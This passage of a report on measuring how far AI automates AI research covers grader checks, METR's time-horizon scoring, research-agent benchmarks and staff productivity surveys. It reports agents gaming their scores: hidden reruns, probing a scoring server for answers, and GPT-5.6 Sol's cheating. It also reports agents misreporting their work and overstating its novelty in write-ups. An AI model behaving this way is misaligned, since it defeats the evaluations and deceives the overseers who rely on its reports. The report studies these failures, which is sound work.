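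### Checks on model graders

Labs can have people read a sample of the graded transcripts. This works well for common errors but easily misses rare ones. If a grading fault affects 0.5% of transcripts, a person who reads 100 of them has only a 39% chance of seeing a single case, and reading them takes 33 hours at 20 minutes per transcript. The reader may also fail to recognise the fault, particularly in a specialist subject or a well-written answer. Having people read only the transcripts on which two graders disagree saves time, but it misses errors that both graders share, so a lab also needs to check some transcripts at random.

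Using a grader from another developer should reduce the problem of models favouring their own writing. It helps less with shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Labs may also be reluctant to send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor.

Outside testers can bring their own questions as well as their own graders, so they can notice that the lab has failed to test for something, which a replacement grader can't do. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But outside testers usually have less time and access than the lab's own staff, and if they use the same few leading models as graders, they will reintroduce some of the shared errors.

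Code is the most independent check when the answer can be tested that way. A program that tests whether a repaired function returns the right number isn't biased toward one model's style. But code can check only what somebody thought to specify, and an agent that writes the check can build its own mistake into it, as in the earlier example of rounding halves. Naam also points out that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. A lab that trusted only such tests would learn very little about whether its model can tell which bugs are worth fixing, even if it learned a lot about whether the model can fix them.

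None of these checks works well on a long research report that reaches a plausible but wrong conclusion. A human reader may not have weeks to repeat the work, another developer's model may also rate the argument as sound, and there is no reference answer for a program to compare it with.

### How the scoring rule changed a result

Even when graders agree about what a model did, someone has to decide how to score it. METR had to do this in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some attempts during a measurement of its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Sol's was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts.

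The figure is lowest when cheating counts as failure and highest when it counts as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gives a figure in between, presumably the 71 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

A simplified example shows how the gap can get so big. METR fits a curve for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the curve has roughly this form:

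success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵇ)

The exponent b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 0.4, which makes the curve fairly flat, and a model makes ten attempts at 32-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR leaves those attempts out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The formula then gives horizons of about 12, 66 and 266 hours. Reclassifying three attempts changes the horizon this much because, on a flat curve, a small change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon.

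The best rule depends on what the number is for. A lab that wants to know how much work it can hand over should count cheating as failure, since the work didn't get done. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, that rule may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. An agent could apply either rule in seconds, but METR can't tell from the transcripts which question it ought to answer. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

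### Judging what the results mean

People still make the final judgements at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, one Anthropic team tested Opus 4.6 for particular dangerous capabilities, and a second team criticised the first team's findings. The results then went to the officer in charge of the company's scaling policy, and the chief executive made the final decision. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next risk level for AI research, so the company relied partly on a survey of its staff.

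Risk ratings don't follow automatically from scores. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

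Close calls leave even more to human judgement. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month, it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. METR's November estimate of the speedup at Anthropic implies that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, but the top of METR's 95% interval implies about 2.4 times. Someone has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate and how many months count as "sustained". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision about the doubling threshold for its November models.

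Claude plays a minor part in Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the assessment, which covers Claude models. This is probably level 2, since Claude comments on a document that people are responsible for. Claude's approval is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, because a misaligned model would also have reason to approve it. An objection from Claude would be more useful, since people could check whether it was right.

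## Tests of whether agents can carry a research project from start to finish

In a research project, someone picks a question, thinks of possible answers, runs experiments to tell them apart, and decides what the results mean. When an idea fails, they have to notice and start again. The success rates labs publish for everyday work mostly cover single steps in this process. Several groups have given agents all or most of a project and compared the results with human work. The tests differ mainly in how much people decided in advance. Agents started with a score to maximise in some tests, a question in others, and little more than a broad theme in one.

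### Projects with a fixed score

Anthropic's speed test on small-model training code, described earlier, is scored in a fixed way, and all the Claude models were given the same test. The rise from about a 3x speedup to about 52x is therefore a sound comparison between them. The size of the speedup is less informative because, as Anthropic points out, it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. A skilled person reaches 4x within a working day and might get well past that in a week.

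A project from April 2026 was closer to real research. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used an open model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. The score was the performance gap recovered:

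gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, recovering 23% of the gap means scoring 64.6%, and recovering 97% means scoring 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000 in model usage and computing. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. People chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three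 times as much as the researchers had.

The comparison with the two researchers is a bit unfair, because they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so their methods were partly fitted to the test.

Results on other tasks give a better idea of how well the agents' methods work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, and that the coding result was still about twice the human one. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but lowered performance in coding.

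The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The researchers may therefore never have tested the best method in production.

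*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a later project that was much harder to game. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each training attempt got about half an hour on one chip. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions. Each fault also had one benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. For every fault, the top method improved the model's score on this hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

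For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each score and try again. The agents' top score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The hidden benchmarks are stronger evidence that the agents' methods work.

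### Choosing the next step

An agent can use a fixed score to see how well an idea worked, but it still has to decide what to try next. Anthropic's next-step test measures that decision directly. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice in 64% of 129 moments when the researcher had gone astray. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

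Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in. Suppose a fraction p of their moves are weak and the rest are strong. The model's suggestion will then be better with probability

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This exceeds one half only when p is above about 68%. A researcher who always followed the model would therefore usually be worse off unless more than two thirds of their own moves were weak. The calculation is rough, because many real moves are neither weak nor strong and the 20% covers several models. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess where the alternative would have led. Still, the second set of moments supports using the model for second opinions rather than letting it direct an investigation.

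### Looking for a new training method

In October 2026, Owen and Bye published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a training technique as good as one that people recently invented. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper in training and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $6,000 at the $2 rate used earlier, and had to beat a strong existing method. They had to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results, and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

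Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put Sol's share of the gain at 15% when they compared methods for the same training time and left out improvements from methods the rules didn't allow.

Newer models did somewhat better because they already seemed to know the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. When Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it still didn't match the original result, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. A training method often works only with the right settings, and an agent that gets a bad result has to work out whether the idea or the implementation is at fault.

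InnovationEval has so far used only one human paper, which describes a success, so the 15% doesn't mean that agents are 15% as good as researchers. Most new training methods that people try presumably fail, and a human team with the same budget and no internet might have found nothing either. The fairest comparison would be to give several human teams the same task and count how many succeed.

### Answering an open question

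Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to maximise. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

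Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and full internet access. People wrote the questions, fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite of each paper. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They also did the rest of the engineering, including repairing crashing servers. Of the 11 people on the project who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

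The researchers who graded the two papers still rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and they said the first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents dropped good hypotheses after small, poorly designed tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

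Small tests make this mistake likely. Suppose an agent has three good ideas, and each quick test has a 30% chance of detecting that an idea works. The agent will reject all three about a third of the time (0.7³). A researcher who expected the tests to miss good ideas would run larger ones before giving up. Both agents had room to do this, since one used only about a third of its model-usage budget and the other about two fifths. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found similar impatience and poor resource management in older models, including GPT-5, so this weakness is not specific to Opus 4.8.

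In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but didn't fix the experiments. The reviews listed serious objections next to trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

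Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. However, some defects were obvious. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, while the human paper had 15.

### Nearly a thousand studies by agents

In the largest test, alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, hosted 936 agents from 35 research groups between 19 August and 12 November 2026. The groups chose the models, broad themes and budgets. Each agent usually led one study and chose its own research question, hypothesis, experiments and analysis. The organisers' report came out on 19 November and had not gone through peer review.

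Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
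| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Another measure from the same study shows a much larger difference in novelty. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents kept to small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. Their budgets may partly explain this, since small models and existing benchmarks are cheap to work with. With more computing power, the agents might have produced more ambitious studies.

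The agents' high marks for matching claims to evidence are also less reassuring than they look. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when important review comments led to checks of the code and data, the checks overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The cases were not a random sample, so this doesn't mean that half of all the agents' papers were wrong, and it doesn't show how human papers would have fared under the same checks. But it does show that a judge that reads only the text can be misled, because a paper may describe a careful experiment while its code does something else. Late in the project, one group started a journal whose AI reviewers reran the experiments and caught errors that text-only reviews had missed.

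Two other reports of success in open-ended research also depend on AI reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an autonomous system whose papers one automated reviewer would accept at a leading conference about 92% of the time. Another reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, rated 72% of the system's papers as meeting a high standard. In a smaller study, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and did the computing on a laptop. All five runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers that read only the papers placed them at or near the level of a conference workshop, which usually has a lower bar than the main conference.

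Approval from an automated reviewer is weak evidence that experts would accept a paper. The Stanford reviewer also recommended accepting early drafts from Kirgis and colleagues' agents, but human experts rejected the final papers. It does reject some work, and accepted no papers from the competing systems in *ScientistTwo*'s comparison. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of such tests, cites a study in which ten of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed automated review. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

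Human peer review has weaknesses too. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop's blind review, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This shows that an agent can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often. In two experiments, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 independent submissions have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

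### What agents claim about their results

A person who hands over a whole project has to rely on the agent's account of it unless they check the work. In InnovationEval, these accounts were misleading. Both agents raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, the habit described earlier in connection with data mixtures. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns briefly and only for some metrics, while Sol didn't mention them at all. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

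The agents also exaggerated how new their work was in their write-ups. They explained their methods in detail, although the methods did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Astra never mentioned SDPO in its submission, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Sol's behaviour in InnovationEval was not a one-off, since its cheating also complicated METR's time-horizon measurement.

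The weak-to-strong agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the programs. Agents also used the scoring server to discover answers to questions with only two possible answers. They took the five predictions they were least sure of, changed one at a time and resubmitted, and if the score rose, the new answer was right. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on gaming.

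Kirgis and colleagues searched the code and logs from their own runs and found no significant gaming of this kind. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. But they also treated a few weak tests as proof that an approach couldn't work. Agents in the alphaXiv project often overstated negative findings too.

The difference may come from the reward. An agent told to maximise a number benefits from anything that raises it, while an agent that has to satisfy a critical reviewer can weaken its claims until there is little left to object to. This is a guess based on a few tests, which also used different models and instructions.

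False negative results could do more damage in a lab than inflated positive ones. Somebody will probably try a method that an agent says improves training, and find out if it doesn't. But if an agent says a method doesn't work, colleagues may drop it and never learn that the test was too small, as with the filter that looked useless because of a caching mistake.

Checking agents' research can take a lot of human time. The team behind the two rejected papers spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying their agents' solutions took much less time than inventing them would have. They could measure how well a proposed method performed by running it on a new dataset, but no comparable test could have shown whether the question in the personas paper was posed sensibly.

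### Where a fixed score helps

Agents have generally done well when people chose the metric in advance, and badly when the agents had to choose the research question or judge their own findings. InnovationEval is an exception, because agents made little progress on it despite having a clear metric and a baseline to beat.

The difference may come from how much time and compute each attempt takes and how good the existing methods are. Agents can quickly time a new version of some training code. Fine-tuning a model in the weak-to-strong project took less than two hours, and Chen and colleagues allowed half an hour. If one useful InnovationEval experiment took 80 chip-hours, the whole compute budget would allow only 37 experiments, too few for an agent to make up for poor choices by trying everything. The InnovationEval agent also had to beat a strong method, whereas most existing methods in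 the weak-to-strong project recovered only about 20% of the gap. A fixed score therefore seems to help most when attempts take little time and compute and there is plenty of room for improvement.

An objective score helps only if the agent is good enough to use it. Even with PaperBench's fixed marking schemes, the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a group of tasks where people scored 41%. On *MLRC-Bench*, another older test with objective scores, the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human score. Agents from that period did better than experts on some AI research tasks when time was short, but worse when both had longer. Agents can now do more, and Owen and Bye expect recent models to score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have.

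In a different exception, Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from human ideas made no clear difference. Besides scoring the ideas they had collected, they started 30 new runs from them and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The result suggests that agents can sometimes choose a direction as well as an experienced researcher can. Starting directions did help a lot in the weak-to-strong project, but they were vague and served to spread the agents out. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents specific ideas in advance, written by Claude, the results got worse. Agents may do better when they are free to respond to their first few experiments than when they are given a detailed plan.

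People had already decided which faults to study and how to measure them, and the agents chose only how to reach a set goal, so the result doesn't show that agents can choose research questions. The researchers also had no chance to change their advice as results came in, which is when a good supervisor is most useful.

Agents can produce more original ideas if people select for originality. Chen and colleagues ran agents that could pursue a method only if a model judged it new enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. But a model did the scoring, and ideas that look original may not turn out well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites earlier work in which reviewers found a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of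 ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects.

How much this matters for frontier labs depends on what their research consists of. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that big conceptual advances are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents that are poor at choosing questions could still do most of that work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. They mention OpenAI's claim in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Such help would support Anthropic's view, but they note that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

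Labs can also turn some open questions into problems with a fixed score. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become designing good evaluations, which is still hard for agents. The score has to take little enough compute for agents to test hundreds of ideas, and it has to predict what will work in a large model. In the weak-to-strong project, people designed the score, and the one method they tried at production scale gave no measurable improvement.

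## What researchers report in surveys and interviews

Labs and outside groups have asked researchers how much AI helps, because people who work with agents every day notice things that logs and benchmarks don't capture, such as whether an agent's analysis saved them time or misled them. The reported gains rose from modest in 2024 to about twelvefold at Anthropic in October 2026, while the pace at which Anthropic's models improve only about doubled.

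### Interviews before agents were common

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits what their work involved and how much of it AI would automate within five years. They said that planning and forming hypotheses were vital but fairly quick, and that coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior people.

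All eight participants expected engineering to drive automation but disagreed about the pace. Two thought that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only a modest effect, and the other four fell in between. One participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

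Owen also showed the eight researchers sample test tasks. In one, an AI system had to replace a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to the others) with a version that uses less compute, then fine-tune the model and measure the result. One researcher said a system that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight said AI that passed such tests would automate a substantial share of their hours, but six also doubted that AI would pass them soon.

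Those doubts look weaker now, because by 2026 the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were doing nearly all the engineering in a research project. Another worry from 2024 still applies. One researcher asked how to interpret an agent's report that a new architecture failed, since the fault could be in the architecture or in the agent's code. That question has become more pressing because agents tend to give up on good ideas after weak tests.

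### Perceived and measured speed

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that is still the main reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes the method. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

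The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Their tasks took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR's Nate Rush told IBM that the study couldn't explain the gap. Quentin Anthony, one of the sixteen participants, compared using a model to pressing a button that has a small chance of solving everything, which he said is more fun than the alternative. He also blamed social media, which distracts people while they wait for the model.

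The trial's measurement of speed is out of date, because the models were much weaker and developers used them as assistants rather than leaving them to work for hours. Developers could still make the same error in their estimates with newer models, because it comes from how people judge their own time. But people are less likely to mistakenly believe in a large speedup than a small one, and someone who finishes a week's work in an afternoon is unlikely to have been slower.

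METR ran another trial in late 2025, but it doesn't provide a newer figure for the gap between what people believed and what was measured. When METR (2026) reported on its 2026 survey of technical workers, it knew of only one study, its first trial, that had collected both for the same people and the same measure.

Trials are also getting harder to run and interpret. METR points out that they cost more as the extra effort of working without AI grows. A developer who would attempt a big rewrite only with an agent also has good reason not to submit it to a trial, because they might be randomly assigned to do it by hand. Trials can therefore miss some of the work where AI helps most, while surveys can greatly overstate the value of that work.

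### Anthropic's study of its staff in 2025

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) summarizes an August 2025 study in which the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 in-depth interviews and studied records of how staff used Claude Code. Staff said they used Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

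The 50% gain is harder to interpret because it includes extra tasks that staff would not otherwise have done. If the reported percentages apply to output, these tasks made up about 16% of everything the staff produced (27% of 60%). If total output rose from 100 units to 150, about 24 of the 150 would be extra tasks and the other 126 would be work that staff would have done anyway. The gain on that work would be 26%, about half the reported 50%.

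*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers at Anthropic could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks to AI. It also describes their concerns about losing skills and eventually their jobs.

Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, allows only a rough comparison with the previous year. It asked people in 2025 to remember what share of their work had involved AI twelve months earlier and to choose a band such as 20–40% or 40–60%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, an increase in someone's use from 39% to 41% would count as a rise of 20 points.

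The questionnaire also began by asking for the respondent's name. Some people may hesitate to tell the company that makes Claude that Claude doesn't help them much, while others may not want to admit that it does most of their job. These pressures work in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell which way they moved the results.

### A staff survey in a risk report

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model.

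METR notes that the surveys in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 participants. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a discussion of another result from an Anthropic system card, in which heavy users reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of over 3x. A few very high answers can produce a difference like this. If 12 people report 2x and four report 7x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.25x.

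METR reviewed the risk report in May 2026 and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It raised four objections to the survey:

- **Sample size.** Suppose 19 people answer and none of them thinks the model could replace a researcher. The true share of staff who think so could still be as high as about 15%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
- **Coarse questions.** On a yes-or-no question about replacing a colleague, a person who thinks the model can do 10% of the job and one who thinks it can do 90% both answer "no". The model could improve a great deal before the survey registered any change.
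- **Framing.** Answers depend on what people think the question is for. Staff may be more cautious about saying "yes" if they know that the answer could affect whether the company can release a model.
- **Calibration.** METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions of this kind.

The examples are illustrations, not Anthropic's results. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The error is small, but one answer is more than 5% of a sample of fewer than 20 people.

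METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked the danger of a large speedup while people were still involved. METR's November investigation at Anthropic supports that objection, because it found that progress had about doubled, mainly through AI assistance.

In a recent set of 25 interviews, 20 of the researchers ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, according to The Attack Surface, a newsletter by the interviewer. They worried that AI could improve much faster than people's ability to oversee it. Their rankings don't measure how much of their work AI already does.

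METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

Anthropic was to respond by revising the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for the changes METR expected but still contains the objections about calibration and partial automation. Anthropic accepted the calibration point in June, when its essay *When AI builds itself* cited METR's research as a reason to think its staff had overestimated their gains.

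### Doing things faster and producing more value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Their answers depended greatly on how the question was worded. The median answer was 3x when METR asked how much faster AI made them, but between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording, when it asked how much more value they produced.

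METR asked respondents three questions about value. The first was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. METR expected the first and third questions to get equivalent answers, but they didn't, which suggests that people find it hard to answer any of the three precisely.

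AI can increase a researcher's speed by more than it increases the value of her work. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on one experiment. With AI, she finishes the same work in 20 hours, but the chips for her next experiment aren't free until Monday. She spends the other 20 hours using an agent to build dashboards that would have taken 180 hours by hand.

Suppose a researcher uses AI to do in a 40-hour week what would have taken her 220 hours without it, including building dashboards she would otherwise have skipped. She can truthfully say that she works 5.5 times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much to the project as eight hours of her old work, and everything else is worth 40, she has produced 48 hours' worth of value, a gain of 1.2x. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may think about speed in the first way, counting tasks they took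 on only because AI made them quick.

METR tried to check the answers of the seven people who gave a figure of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In one other case, it believed that agents were doing an impressive amount of work, though they probably increased the quantity of work more than its value.

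Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking they were more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, but accepts that they may have given it too much weight.

METR recommends that labs ask about value instead of speed, use larger samples, and question managers or productivity specialists rather than individual researchers. A manager can see whether projects finish sooner, which a researcher pleased with a fast agent may not notice.

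### From 4x to 12x at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should have excluded the dashboards in the example above.

Anthropic found the 4x answer plausible but expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower", because many people may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. There are two ways to estimate how much lower from METR's trial, but neither is clearly right, since the people, tools and tasks were all different. Tasks in the trial took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed, and applying that ratio to the poll would reduce 4x to about 2.7x. The developers also underestimated the time by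 39 percentage points of the original time. A 4x gain means work takes 25% of its original time, and adding 39 points makes that 64%, a gain of about 1.6x.

Later polls gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae gives the October figure as "up to" 12 times, so it may not be a typical answer.

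| When | Who answered | Reported output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | about 1.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff using Mythos Preview | about 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Staff using Mythos 5 | about 6x |
| October 2026 | Staff using the best internal model | about 12x |

The polls differed in their questions and respondents, so the rows don't form a proper trend. According to Infobae, METR considered the recent polls very weak evidence because they were informal Slack polls that staff had answered with little effort. METR also pointed out that making individuals more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

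### What OpenAI's staff would give up

In a survey reported in November 2026, OpenAI asked staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, instead of asking for a multiplier. OpenAI reports median answers of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* puts the sample at 101 members of the research organisation.

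The headcount answer implies a rough productivity multiplier. Someone who would just barely trade a team of ten without agents for a team of six with them must think agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If agents really made everyone four times as productive, the team could lose 75% of its members and still do the same work.

The lower answer doesn't prove that the true gain is 1.7x. Colleagues supply ideas and specialist knowledge that extra output from the rest of the team can't replace, and few people would willingly give up four teammates. The question was also hypothetical, so respondents faced no consequences for their answers.

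METR had asked its respondents a similar question, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treated this as weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit from an employee's tools. OpenAI's question partly solves that problem by asking about the team's resources instead. METR suggests also taking away some people's access for a month, with a known probability, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully.

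The two medians also suggest that losing a given share of computing power would hurt research at OpenAI more than losing the same share of staff, since staff would give up a smaller share of their chips than of their colleagues. However, the medians differ by only ten points and come from separate questions, and researchers may have found it easier to imagine a smaller team than a smaller cluster.

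Some of OpenAI's pretraining researchers gave agents more credit for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra than their colleagues in post-training and safety did. They said they had developed solutions with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff generally thought they were still better than agents at choosing promising research directions. One pretraining researcher agreed but wasn't at all sure this would remain true for long.

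### Why a 4x gain may not double the pace of progress

In September 2026, six months after a poll in which its staff reported a 4x gain, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi. The poll and the finding can both be right, because how long a project takes depends only partly on researchers' work.

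Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

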